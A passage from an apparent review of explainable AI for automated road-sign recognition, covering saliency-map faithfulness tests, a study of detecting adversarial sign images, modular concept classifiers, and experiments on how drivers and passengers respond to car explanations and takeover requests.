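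A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different reading. For the taped sign in McAfee's test, it might be "without the longer middle stroke, the reading would have been 35". This is more useful to an engineer than a bright spot over the 3, because it identifies the feature that changed the number. However, the smallest change that alters a network's output is often a faint pattern across the whole image. Attackers look for such patterns, but they explain nothing to a person. A useful method must therefore search only for changes that people can see and that could occur on a road.

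### Classifiers built from readable parts

All these methods explain an already trained network. In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues build the explanation into the classifier. They defined 43 visual features, or concepts, for the signs in the German benchmark, covering shape, main colour, border colour, digits and symbols. A separate neural network, called a module, detects each concept. For a 120 sign, the modules for a round shape, a white surface, a red border and the digits 0, 1 and 2 should all respond, and the others should not.

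A simple rule then compares the modules' outputs with a table of what each sign should contain and selects the nearest match. If the classifier reads 30 as 80, an engineer can check whether the module for the digit 3 failed, the module for the digit 8 responded wrongly, or both. This explains more than a saliency map does, and it is faithful in one respect by design, because the final reading depends only on the listed outputs. But each module is still an ordinary neural network, so it remains unclear why it mistook a 3 for an 8.

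The modular classifier classified 97.66% of the test images correctly. It made about four times as many errors as the committee of networks that won the original competition. Heidemann and colleagues used the same basic network for every module and expect they could improve it, so the extra errors are not necessarily a result of making the classifier readable.

### Detecting altered signs from the explanation

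If an adversarial alteration changed the network's explanation in a recognisable way, software could raise an alarm even when people notice nothing. Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) proposed NoiseCAM, which applies this idea by combining two relatives of Grad-CAM. GradCAM++ gives each channel one weight, while LayerCAM gives every position in a channel its own weight, which is the gradient at that position or zero if the gradient is negative. NoiseCAM subtracts the second weight from the first. The remainder is the part of the channel's overall importance that the gradient at that position does not account for, and NoiseCAM treats it as a trace of the attack.

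Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested NoiseCAM on the German benchmark in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection*. They trained a fairly small network on 32-by-32-pixel images, and it classified 90.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever increases the network's error, at four strengths from 0.01 to 0.10. More than 80% of the attacks on correctly classified images succeeded at moderate strengths, and more than 90% at higher strengths.

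A useful alarm must distinguish an attack from harmless interference. The team therefore added random Gaussian noise, with the same mean and variance as the adversarial changes, to copies of the images. This noise rarely changed the network's classification. The team computed a NoiseCAM score for each noisy image and used the median as the alarm threshold, so any image with a higher score counted as attacked.

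With this threshold, the detector flagged 38.1% of the attacked images and sorted 44.0% of all images correctly, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. In a second evaluation, the team took the thresholds from a separate set of validation images, and accuracy rose to between 51.8% and 52.9%.

The detector's accuracy was about 53% over attacked and harmless images together. The preprint's abstract incorrectly describes this figure as the share of adversarial inputs identified. The detector flagged a lower share of the attacked images, and that share fell as the attack grew stronger.

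The preprint does not state a false-alarm rate, but its other figures imply one. At the greatest strength, precision was 55%, meaning that 55 of every 100 alarms were genuine. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and harmless images, which fits the reported accuracies, the false-alarm rates are those in the third column:

| Evaluation | Attacked images flagged | Harmless images flagged (calculated) | Accuracy |
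|---|---|---|---|
| Median of noisy images as threshold | 38.1% | about 50% | 44.0% |
| Validation threshold, weakest attack | 45.2% | about 42% | 51.8% |
| Validation threshold, strongest attack | 32.3% | about 26% | 52.9% |

These rates would make NoiseCAM a poor basis for referral. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 readings were wrong. If attacks had caused all 100, a detector with the rates in the last row would refer 32 of them to a person, along with about 2,600 correct readings. A reviewer who corrected nine in ten of the wrong readings referred would reduce errors overall only if they spoiled fewer than 1.1% of the correct ones. The limit for the invented monitor in that example was 14.5%.

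Pan and colleagues also tried to detect attacks from the network's confidence in its reading, a much simpler signal, and this worked better. They compared the methods by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. NoiseCAM reached 0.52 to 0.53 in the second evaluation, and confidence reached 0.78 to 0.83.

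The confidence detector flagged more than 90% of attacked images at every attack strength, but its accuracy of 57.1% to 67.1% implies that it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The preprint describes this accuracy as lower than that of the explanation-based methods, but its figures show that it was higher. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

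Performance also varied by sign. Against the strongest attack, the area under the curve was about 0.73 to 0.76 for the 60 km/h limit, the no-passing sign and the ban on vehicles over 3.5 tonnes. It was around 0.35 or lower for the 20 km/h limit, roadworks and "keep left", so attacked images of these signs tended to look less suspicious than harmless ones. Performance was also poor for several warning signs, including those for curves, bumps and ice.

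The sample images suggest why the method performed poorly. After a successful attack, the maps still covered much the same parts of the sign but were a little fainter and more spread out. An engineer comparing the maps by eye would also have had little evidence of an attack.

The test covers one network. Pan and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to that network's simplicity and to the small, unevenly lit images, and they note that NoiseCAM had done considerably better on larger photographs of everyday objects. Their description of the experiment is also inconsistent. In the method section they name the attack program DLFuzz, which found usable alterations for only 52% of the images, but in the results section they report attacks with the fast gradient sign method.

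The January 2026 preprint had not been peer reviewed. In March, Pan and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection*, in the journal *Mathematics*. In that version's abstract, they name only the fast gradient sign method and describe the detector as "only marginally above random discrimination".

### Testing whether a map is faithful

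NoiseCAM's failure to detect attacks does not show that saliency maps are unfaithful, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. If an attack works by changing how the network interprets the digits, a faithful map should still highlight the digits.

In a deletion test, software removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and tracks the class score. The score should drop quickly if the map is faithful. For example, if covering the top tenth of the pixels lowers the score for "60" from 0.95 to 0.30, while covering a random tenth lowers it only to 0.85, the map has found pixels that matter to this network. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so the score should rise quickly if the map is faithful. Researchers usually summarise either test by the area under the resulting curve, which should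 be small for deletion and large for insertion.

Both tests are complicated by the need to fill the covered pixels with something. A sign with a grey hole in it looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the network has lost the evidence it relies on. One precaution is to repeat the test with different fillings. *MorphoSHAP* reports that its own method's performance held up when mid-grey was replaced with blur, random noise, white, black or the image's average colour. Another precaution is to retrain the network on the covered images, but this takes much longer and tests the retrained network rather than the original.

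Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more basic test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change. Grad-CAM passed the test, but maps from some other methods, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed. Those maps still traced the edges of objects, so they looked convincing even though the network no longer recognised anything.

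Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in 2023 that maps with no useful information can score well on weight-randomisation tests, because random speckle also changes when the weights do. They also found that strongly active channels tend to remain influential after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good map may not change completely. These tests can identify a method whose maps depend little on the network, but they are a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

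*Feature salience* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers controlled what the network could learn. They trained classifiers to distinguish animals from vehicles, using 15,000 photographs of each. In one version of the training data, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures, which made brightness a useful clue. They then measured how much importance each explanation method gave to brightness for classifiers trained with and without this clue. All the methods except Deconvolution behaved alike, and the researchers conclude that these methods assign importance mainly by pixel intensity.

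The finding is a problem for sign recognition because designers give signs strong contrasts so that people will notice them. A map may highlight black digits on a white disc because the network relies on them, or only because they stand out. Tests on photographs of animals and vehicles cannot show which is true of a sign classifier. Engineers could find out by adding a conspicuous but irrelevant mark to sign images and checking whether the map highlights it even when the network does not use it.

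### Written reasons from driving models

Some newer driving systems are vision-language models that generate both a path for the car and a sentence of reasoning. The false account of a red light that Atakishiyev and colleagues obtained came instead from a separate video model that was not driving the car. Even when a driving model's text agrees with its plan, the text may not be the reason for the plan. For example, a model might produce "limit 60, slowing down" and slow down only because the car in front is braking.

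Researchers can test this by removing the reasoning and checking whether the plan changes. Song, Huai and colleagues did so in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), with models they had trained to write out their reasoning before planning a path. Removing the reasoning made little difference to the quality of the plans, while removing information about the car's motion and route made them much worse. The team interprets this to mean that the reasoning was largely a by-product of training and did not drive the plan. An engineer who corrected a misread sign in the written reasoning could not count on the car behaving differently.

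Another way to check a written reason is to estimate how much each object in the scene affects the model's output. *What Do They See?* (2026) does this for a vision-language-action model, which converts images and text into driving commands. On average, traffic lights had more influence than cars or people. But the ranking of objects within a scene was not stable, and the researchers conclude that the model's output rarely depends on a single object. If that is right, an explanation that names one sign as the reason for braking will often be a simplification.

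The study also shows how hard it is to judge whether a model responds correctly to what is in an image. The researchers' software could determine the colour of only 119 of 531 traffic lights, partly because of darkness and overexposure. For the rest, the researchers could not use this method to tell whether the model had reacted to red or green.

### Explanations as a debugging tool

Explanations are more likely to help before release, when engineers can use them to look for shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it. If most pictures of a deer warning have trees behind them, a network may learn to rely on the trees. An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal this if the test pictures come from the same roads. A saliency map might, even if it is not perfectly faithful, because it only has to raise a suspicion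 that a direct test can confirm.

In 2019, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues reported heat maps showing that an image classifier recognised many horses by a photographer's source tag in the corner of the picture. To confirm this, they removed the tag, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The accuracy score had not revealed the problem because the test pictures contained the tag too.

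*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) measures the size of such an effect in networks that identify vehicles in radar images. When the vehicle was blanked out and only a narrow frame of background remained, a network still identified the vehicle type correctly in 73.3% of images in one dataset, about seven times the rate expected by chance. In a second dataset, a network given only the background was right 75.6% of the time in scenes used for training but 6.9% of the time in new ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 percentage points, to 30.8%.

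In this example, the researchers applied a remedy and retested the network on scenes it had not seen, but nearly 70% of its readings there were still wrong. They had found the shortcut by covering parts of the image and measuring accuracy, without a saliency map. Engineers could do the same with road signs by blanking out the sign and testing whether the classifier can still guess it. This test is easy to run and gives an error rate rather than a picture that somebody has to interpret.

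Information about where a network should look can also improve its training. In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 20 people in a driving simulator and trained a model to predict where drivers look. They used these predictions early in a simulated driving agent's training to steer its attention towards the same places. In a town it had not seen before, the agent followed another car without a collision in 62% of trials, compared with 18% for an agent trained without this guidance. In a left turn across traffic, the figures were 65% and 33%.

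Guidance also helped when it did not come from people. In four further scenarios with hidden pedestrians or cars, the team replaced the predicted gaze with class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. Success rates were 63% to 83% with these maps, 66% to 84% with human gaze, 21% to 75% with no guidance, and 23% to 72% with random guidance. The improvement therefore came from directing the agent to the relevant places.

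Results varied widely between training runs, and the agent controlled only the accelerator and brake. Its input was a simplified picture in which the simulator had already labelled every object, so it could not have misread a sign. The experiment supports using training to correct what a network attends to, but does not show that an engineer will find the right correction by looking at a map.

Heidemann and colleagues come close to a full cycle of finding a fault in a road-sign classifier, fixing it and testing again. Their table of concepts showed that the yield sign differed from most triangular warning signs only in having no symbol. If the module for an animal symbol failed, the classifier would therefore mistake an animal warning for a yield sign, which the team considered potentially hazardous. Because yield signs point downwards and the warning signs point upwards, the team split the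 concept "triangular" into two by direction, which increased the number of differences from one to three.

To simulate mistakes by the modules, they then changed up to 5% of the correct concept labels. With the two kinds of triangle, accuracy on the yield sign declined much less as the mistakes increased, and the other signs were barely affected. The readable structure let the team find and fix the weakness before training any modules. However, their own list of concepts had created the weakness, and an ordinary network might never have had it. The retest also used labels instead of photographs, so it did not measure how much the change improves recognition of real yield signs.

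In the same table, the signs for 20 and 120 km/h have a similar weakness. They differ only in the concept for the digit 1, so a classifier that missed that digit could read 120 as 20. Splitting a shape would not help, but adding a concept for the number of digits would give the signs a second difference.

Heidemann and colleagues also used the modules' individual scores to pick four weak modules, then added training images for them from African, Arabic and Belgian sign collections. The module for the exclamation mark improved from 91.05% to 95.52%. The other three also improved on average, though their results varied considerably between training runs. The accuracy of the whole classifier rose from 97.66% to 97.83%, or about 21 fewer errors among the 12,630 test images. Some of this gain may be due to chance, because the team had picked the four modules by their scores on those same images.

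## Experiments with drivers and passengers who receive explanations

Drivers and passengers receive explanations while the car is moving and can't spend days checking them as an engineer can, so an explanation's value depends on how people react to it as well as on whether it is right. Researchers measure these reactions in three ways. They ask people how they feel, such as how far they trust the car or how comfortable they would be relying on it. They test what people understand, for instance by asking why the car braked. They also record how soon people take control, how smoothly they steer or brake, and whether they crash.

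Explanations can affect comfort, understanding, trust and behaviour differently. Suppose a car misreads a 60 sign as 80 and displays "limit 80, accelerating". A passenger who finds the message reassuring gives the car a good rating and lets it speed up. Another passenger, who saw the real sign, gives it a bad rating and presses a button to slow it down. If a study measured only comfort, the first reaction would count as the better result. Understanding helps people notice the error, but they must act to change the car's speed. Trust affects both whether people look for errors and whether they act on them.

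### Ratings when an explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how wrong explanations affect people's opinion of an automated car. Their 232 participants, with an average age of 23.6, took part online from around the United States. They watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds while a computer voice and text on the dashboard explained what the car was doing and why.

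Each participant saw nine situations in three versions. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate version gave exactly that explanation. In the second version, the car named the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist. In the third, it announced that it was merging right because of a cyclist, so both the action and the reason were wrong. The car drove identically, and correctly, in all three. These are the average ratings, with the choice between car and self converted to a percentage:

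| Rating after the video | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The team estimated each effect with a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between situations. A wrong reason lowered comfort by 1.08 points, satisfaction by 3.24 and confidence by 1.46. When the stated action was also wrong, the drops were 1.85, 4.16 and 2.29 points. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of roughly 2.6 points for individual ratings, so comfort fell by about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and satisfaction by 1.2 to 1.6, a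 very large one.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell although the driving had not changed. The reaction may be sensible, because a passenger who hears the car call a pedestrian a cyclist has some reason to doubt what the car perceives if the same software drives the car and explains its driving. If a separate program writes the explanations, the mistake is little evidence of how well the car drives.

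Wrongly stated actions that would have caused a crash if the car had carried them out lowered satisfaction by a further 0.46 points and confidence by 0.45. In their discussion, Kaufman and colleagues say that people were also "far less comfortable" in these cases, but the estimated drop in comfort was 0.38 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The effects seem to have been confined to the videos. General trust in automated vehicles was much the same before and after the experiment, although participants felt afterwards that they understood the vehicles' decisions less well.

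### Rating a car and catching a misreading

These results do not show whether people would catch a misread sign, because the experiment pairs a wrong explanation with correct driving. After a misreading, the driving is usually wrong and the explanation is accurate, since a message such as "limit 80, accelerating" accurately describes what the software read. In the experiment, the right response to a wrong message was to leave the car alone. Yet the share of answers in favour of taking control rose from 63.5% with accurate explanations to 84.0% with the worst ones. In a real car, those people would have taken over from a system that was driving well. For referral, the experiment is much more informative about how people might overrule correct readings than about how many wrong ones they would correct.

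Kaufman and colleagues accidentally created a situation closer to a misreading. They dropped three of their 27 scenarios from the analysis because the car had not driven properly, and in one of these it had exceeded the speed limit, as a car that had misread the limit would.

Participants were also unusually likely to notice errors, because two of every three explanations were wrong and each person saw the same drive with different explanations. If a car misread one sign in a hundred, an occupant would see 99 correct messages for each wrong one. The large drop in satisfaction suggests that many participants noticed the errors, but the researchers did not ask them to identify what was wrong. Participants also had no controls, and the car would not crash if they did nothing.

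A laboratory experiment by Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), reported in *A Transparency Paradox?*, came somewhat closer to a real journey by seating 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The participants heard explanations of an automated car's actions, such as that it was stopping because the light was red. Some explanations were vague enough to hide mistakes in the car's perception. Others were specific and revealed either a few mistakes or many. The researchers focused on minor mistakes, such as taking a van for a bus.

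Participants felt less safe and more anxious when specific explanations revealed many mistakes than when they revealed few. Their wish to take control differed between vague explanations and specific ones that revealed many mistakes, but not between specific ones that revealed few mistakes and many. The experiment measured only the wish, because participants could not take control. Omeiza and colleagues claim in the abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but they report in the introduction that whether explanations were vague or specific had no significant effect on perceived safety.

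These findings give a carmaker that wants calm passengers a reason to hide small errors. The anxiety could improve safety if it led someone to intervene at the right moment, or reduce it if it led them to grab the wheel because of a van, and ratings can't show which effect it would have.

### What people understand

Understanding is harder to measure than comfort because researchers need questions with right and wrong answers. Molaei, Robert and Banovic began *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) by finding out what passengers would ask. They showed 17 people six videos of real drives, two of which ended in a crash and two in a near-crash. Participants could then type questions to the car, and a researcher secretly wrote the answers from notes that experts had made about each drive. The participants asked more than 300 questions, some of which challenged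 the car's decisions.

In a second experiment, Molaei and colleagues tested how well 83 people understood the car's decisions under four conditions: no explanation, a written explanation, answers to the participant's own questions, or both the written explanation and the answers. People understood the decisions better with both than with no explanation or with answers alone. In their summary of the results, the researchers do not claim that the combination was better than the written explanation alone, so much of the benefit may have come from the text.

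Participants believed they were watching an automated vehicle, but the videos came from a study of ordinary human drivers. The explanations therefore described what a person had done and drew on expert notes written afterwards. An automated vehicle would have to base its explanation on its own perception. If it had misread a speed-limit sign, its answer to "Why are you speeding up?" would repeat the error, and a passenger could understand the car's decision clearly without realising that the limit was wrong.

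The questions also came after the drive, which would suit an investigator or someone reporting a problem to the manufacturer. A passenger cannot hold a conversation about a speed sign in the two or three seconds before the car passes it.

### Messages and driving performance

In 2015, Koo and colleagues used a driving simulator to test how explanations affect driving. They compared "how" messages, which describe the car's action, with "why" messages, which give the reason, and with both together. If the car brakes automatically, the "how" message would be that it is braking, and the "why" message would be that there is an obstacle ahead. According to Kaufman and colleagues' summary of the results, drivers were safest when they received both messages but preferred the "why" message alone.

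This is an early example of drivers preferring the less safe message, which a carmaker would have chosen if it had only asked for their opinion. But the messages accompanied actions that the car had good reason to take. They helped drivers work with the car, which is a different task from recognising that the car has made a mistake.

In a more recent driving-simulator study, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang tested 39 drivers with different amounts of information from the car. The drivers preferred more information, but Wang found signs that they responded more slowly to road hazards when they got it. In conditionally automated (level 3) driving, the driver may have to take over, so slower responses could cancel out any benefit from the extra information.

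### How long it takes to take over

Takeover experiments measure how quickly and how well a person takes control when the car issues a takeover request. Takeover time usually runs from the request to the person's first deliberate movement of the controls, and takeover quality covers things such as how smoothly the car then moves. The comparison of 4 and 7 seconds' notice mentioned earlier comes from a takeover experiment.

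In that experiment, Huang and Pitts (2022), in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, put 24 students aged 20 to 29 in a simulated level 3 car. It travelled at 60 mph in the middle lane of a motorway while the students played a spot-the-difference game with their hands in their laps. From time to time, roadworks blocked the lane, and the car gave a one-second signal either 4 or 7 seconds before it would reach them. The signal was a yellow circle on the screen, a beep, a vibration at the waist or some combination of these. The students then had to brake to switch off the automation and move into whichever neighbouring lane had more room. Each of them did this 28 times. The averages were:

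| Measure | 4 seconds' notice | 7 seconds' notice |
|---|---|---|
| First movement of the wheel or accelerator | 1.75 s | 1.79 s |
| Start of the lane change | 2.90 s | 2.91 s |
| Maximum combined acceleration | 11.23 m/s² | 10.67 m/s² |

The students reacted only 0.04 seconds faster with the shorter notice, and a car at 60 mph travels about 1 metre in that time. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.034). The effect size (partial eta squared = 0.18) is high because each student was compared with themselves, which removes most of the variation between people. For safety, the three extra seconds of the longer notice matter far more, since they give the driver another 80 metres.

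The gain in quality was modest too. Maximum acceleration was 5% lower with 7 seconds' notice (p = 0.007, partial eta squared 0.27). Huang and Pitts calculated this maximum by combining the strongest forward or backward acceleration with the strongest sideways one, even if they occurred at different moments. The result can therefore be higher than the car's actual acceleration at any instant, and it does not directly measure collisions.

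The type of signal affected takeover time more than the amount of notice did. Students took an average of 2.00 seconds to take over after a beep alone and 1.63 seconds after a light combined with a vibration. None of these signals was an explanation. A spoken explanation such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" lasts nearly four seconds at an ordinary speaking rate, so a person who waited for the end would react even later.

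These times make it look difficult to refer a speed sign to a person. In the earlier example of a sign that lowers the limit from 35 to 25 mph, a person had 1.3 seconds to respond once the software had filled its image buffer. The average student took longer than that to move the controls, even though the students had practised for ten minutes, expected a request about every two minutes, and knew that each one was justified. They had to look at the traffic and choose a lane, but did not have to work out whether the car had misread something. However, someone who only has to confirm a number need not take hold of the wheel, so answering a question about a sign could take less time.

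A fast reaction can also be a sign of pressure. *Multimodal Takeover Request Displays for Semi-automated Vehicles* describes another simulator experiment, in which 24 participants each received 12 takeover requests while playing an online game. Of the warning times tested, three seconds produced the fastest reactions, but participants reported a high workload.

Takeover times also leave out the time an occupant needs to notice a confident misreading, for which the car makes no request.

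### Displays of what the car perceives

A display can show what the car has detected without explaining its actions. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested such displays on the road in vehicles fitted with a mixed-reality system, which adds computer graphics to a person's view. They compared graphics showing what the car perceived, graphics showing what it was paying attention to, and both together. The graphics were either always visible or shown only in risky situations.

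Graphics showing what the car detected improved perceived usability, trust, safety and situational awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. They did this without adding mental effort, even though they did not explain the car's actions. Kim and colleagues also suggest using the estimated probability of a traffic hazard to decide when to show an explanation, particularly if passengers feel overwhelmed.

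For road signs, this kind of display has an advantage over a sentence. If the car draws "80" next to a sign that reads 60, the passenger can compare the two at a glance without having to remember the sign. A missed sign would be harder to spot, because the passenger would have to notice that a label was absent. These are predictions about how people would use the display. Kim and colleagues studied passengers' experience, and a rise in trust doesn't show that passengers spot more errors. More trust might even lead them to look less often.

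Road tests are expensive, so researchers still use videos. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), participants in a three-day study watched a recorded drive and were told to imagine sitting in the vehicle while it assessed the scene and the intentions of pedestrians and other drivers. Participants who only imagine a ride cannot show whether they would brake during a real drive. Spreading a study over several days is useful, though, because opinions of a display may change once it is no longer new.

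Other displays show how uncertain the car is. Omeiza and colleagues describe two experiments by Kunze and colleagues. In one, an animated heartbeat that varied with the car's uncertainty helped operators adjust their trust and improved their situational awareness. In the other, a display at the edge of the operator's field of view lowered their workload and helped them take over more effectively. This effect on behaviour supports telling people when the car is uncertain. Such a display would not help with a confident misreading, though, because it would show no uncertainty.

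### Automation bias, vigilance and overload

Even a person with the time and controls to correct a mistake may not do so. Automation bias is one cause. People who have often seen a machine be right save effort by accepting its next answer, and an explanation can make that answer more convincing. In a 2024 experiment by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, which Kaufman and colleagues cite, non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believed the system even when the explanation was wrong. The researchers attribute this to a halo effect, in which people with a good impression of the system assume it is correct without checking.

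Kaufman and colleagues argue that driving is different because ordinary people know enough about it to recognise errors. That is plausible when the car misclassifies a pedestrian as a cyclist, but less so when it gives a wrong but realistic speed limit, such as 45 instead of 35.

A separate problem is that reliable automation reduces vigilance, the readiness to notice and respond to a rare event over a long period, because nothing happens for so long. In 2018, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them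 about the system's limits.

This is a warning against relying on an attentive driver to correct a misread sign. The object on the track was in plain view and hitting it was obviously wrong, whereas a mistaken speed limit is harder to notice and often has no immediate consequence. Most experiments on explanations are also too short, or their errors too frequent, to reproduce this loss of readiness. The students in Huang and Pitts's experiment received 28 requests in about 75 minutes, but the driver of a good system might go weeks between serious misreadings.

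Overload occurs when a person has more information than they can process in the time available. The slower responses to hazards in Wang's experiment are the clearest sign of overload here, especially because the drivers had wanted the additional information. A car that explains every sign would add dozens of messages to an ordinary journey, nearly all of them correct and unnecessary. The occupant may stop listening, which would also increase automation bias.

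More messages might keep a person involved, but they add to the load, and sending fewer leaves the person with less to do between errors. The display that Kim and colleagues tie to traffic risk is a compromise, but it responds to dangerous traffic rather than to the car's errors. A misread speed limit on an empty road would not necessarily trigger it.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

Overreliance means accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong. Kaufman and colleagues note that the evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce it, even though they give people something to check.

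A 2021 study by Kenny, Ford and colleagues found a negative effect of explanations in a task similar to reading speed limits. A neural network classified handwritten digits and, as an explanation, showed participants similar digits from its training data. People who saw these examples judged the network's wrong answers to be more correct than did people who saw no examples. For instance, if the network reads a smudged 3 as an 8, a few untidy 8s from the training data might make the mistake look understandable, and a person might start to see the 8 too.

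Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can instead reduce overreliance on AI. In five experiments with 731 participants, people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the answer easy to check. The benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

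Differences in how hard the explanations are to check could account for much of the disagreement. People can quickly test a highlighted path through a maze by seeing whether it runs into a wall. Similar-looking digits support the network's answer but give people no way to refute it. If so, explanations of road signs should help when they point to something the occupant can verify. A picture of the sign next to the number "80" would let the occupant check the reading, provided the digits were legible. A saliency map over the digits wouldn't help with this, because it would look much the same whether the reading was right or wrong.

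As with the taped speed sign, the person probably also needs to know the right answer independently of the system. The system's error rate and the consequences of a mistake probably affect how closely people check. A taxi passenger who believes that an unnecessary stop will only delay the journey has little incentive to examine every message. None of these experiments with digits and mazes took place in a moving vehicle, where a person may already have passed the sign by the time they decide to check.

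Ratings collected by Kaufman and colleagues suggest that explanations can also make people rely on the system too little. To show that explanations help, a study therefore has to count both the wrong readings people accept and the correct ones they override.

### How rarely researchers test explanations with people

Most proposals for explainable AI do not reach this stage of testing. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the academic database Scopus for English-language papers and preprints whose title or abstract contained "XAI" or a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". The search, which excluded reviews and workshop papers, returned 18,254 papers from about a decade, on all uses of AI.

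The team then searched these papers for phrases that indicate a test with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and 253 papers matched. Three people scored each one. They discarded 16 as off topic, found no evaluation with people in 109, and found one in the remaining 128. The headline figure of 0.7% is 128 divided by 18,254.

That figure is best read as a lower bound, because nobody examined the other 18,001 papers. The search terms were also narrow, requiring a word such as "user" or "human" shortly before a word such as "test", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview". Neither the common phrase "user study" nor the word "participants" counted, so the search would have missed abstracts that used only those terms. Suh and colleagues respond that even if they had missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would still be only 7%.

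A smaller review that they cite, by Nauta and colleagues, surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five evaluated explanations with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. That review covers a narrower selection of papers, but it did not depend on particular phrases appearing in abstracts. The true share across the field may well be several times 0.7%, but testing with people would still be the exception. The developers who judged their own heat maps of Chinese road signs by eye followed the more common practice.

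Evaluations with people can be undemanding. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some tests had only two or three experts. Suh and colleagues also found many evaluations that amounted to asking people whether they considered the method explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. A sign-recognition display could do well on both questions without helping drivers notice a wrong speed limit.

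## Audits of human review before release and the rules that require it

Most human checking of road-sign software happens before the software is used on the road. Annotators look at camera images and record which sign each one shows. Engineers train the classifier on some of these labels and test it against the rest. Annotators' mistakes can therefore affect both the software and the test score meant to reveal its errors. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes perfect labelling as an elusive goal and notes that poor labels can make a test overestimate or underestimate a network's performance.

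### How people label and check signs

A labelling project starts with written instructions. For signs, these must specify, for example, whether a limit for lorries counts as a speed limit and what to do when the digits are too small to read. Even careful annotators will produce inconsistent labels if they answer such questions differently. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) ranks consistency as the most important criterion of label quality.

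*The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) describes how annotators labelled street images from around the world. Annotators approved an image, drew a box around each sign, and then chose the matching design from a set of templates. There were too many designs to memorise, and the dataset's makers knew of no list of sign types that is valid worldwide. Annotators also marked signs that were partly hidden or impossible to classify. Because the steps were done separately, at least two people saw each sign. This is a weaker check than two independent labels, since someone can draw a box around a sign without deciding what it means.

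In independent labeling, two annotators classify the same sign without seeing each other's answers, and a more experienced person adjudicates when they differ. Suppose each annotator mislabels 100 of 10,000 signs. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about one sign. But if 50 of the signs are so small or dirty that they mislead everyone in the same way, the annotators will agree on 50 wrong labels, and the adjudicator will never see them.

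A random-sample audit can find such shared mistakes if the auditor has better information, such as a close-up from later in the same drive. The sample has to be fairly large. An auditor who finds 5 wrong labels among 500 can estimate the error rate at 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%.

After release, a manufacturer can keep checking the system by collecting images where the camera and the map disagreed, or where a driver overrode the limit, and having people label them for training and testing. Carlton and Eshete recommend a traceability matrix, a table that links each incident report to the list of known risks and to the test plans. An auditor can then see whether a failure on the road led to a new test, but only if a person or an automated check noticed the failure.

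Several organisations usually share this work. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) studied six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK to find out how labelling errors arise and spread through the supply chain. Practitioners said the resulting classification of errors was useful for tracing causes and reviewing suppliers. Their approval is evidence that the classification is practical, but it does not show that using it reduces labelling errors.

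### How many labels are wrong

On the German road-sign benchmark, the average human subject disagreed with the official label on 1.16% of the images. The subjects saw only small cropped images, so most of these disagreements were probably their own mistakes.

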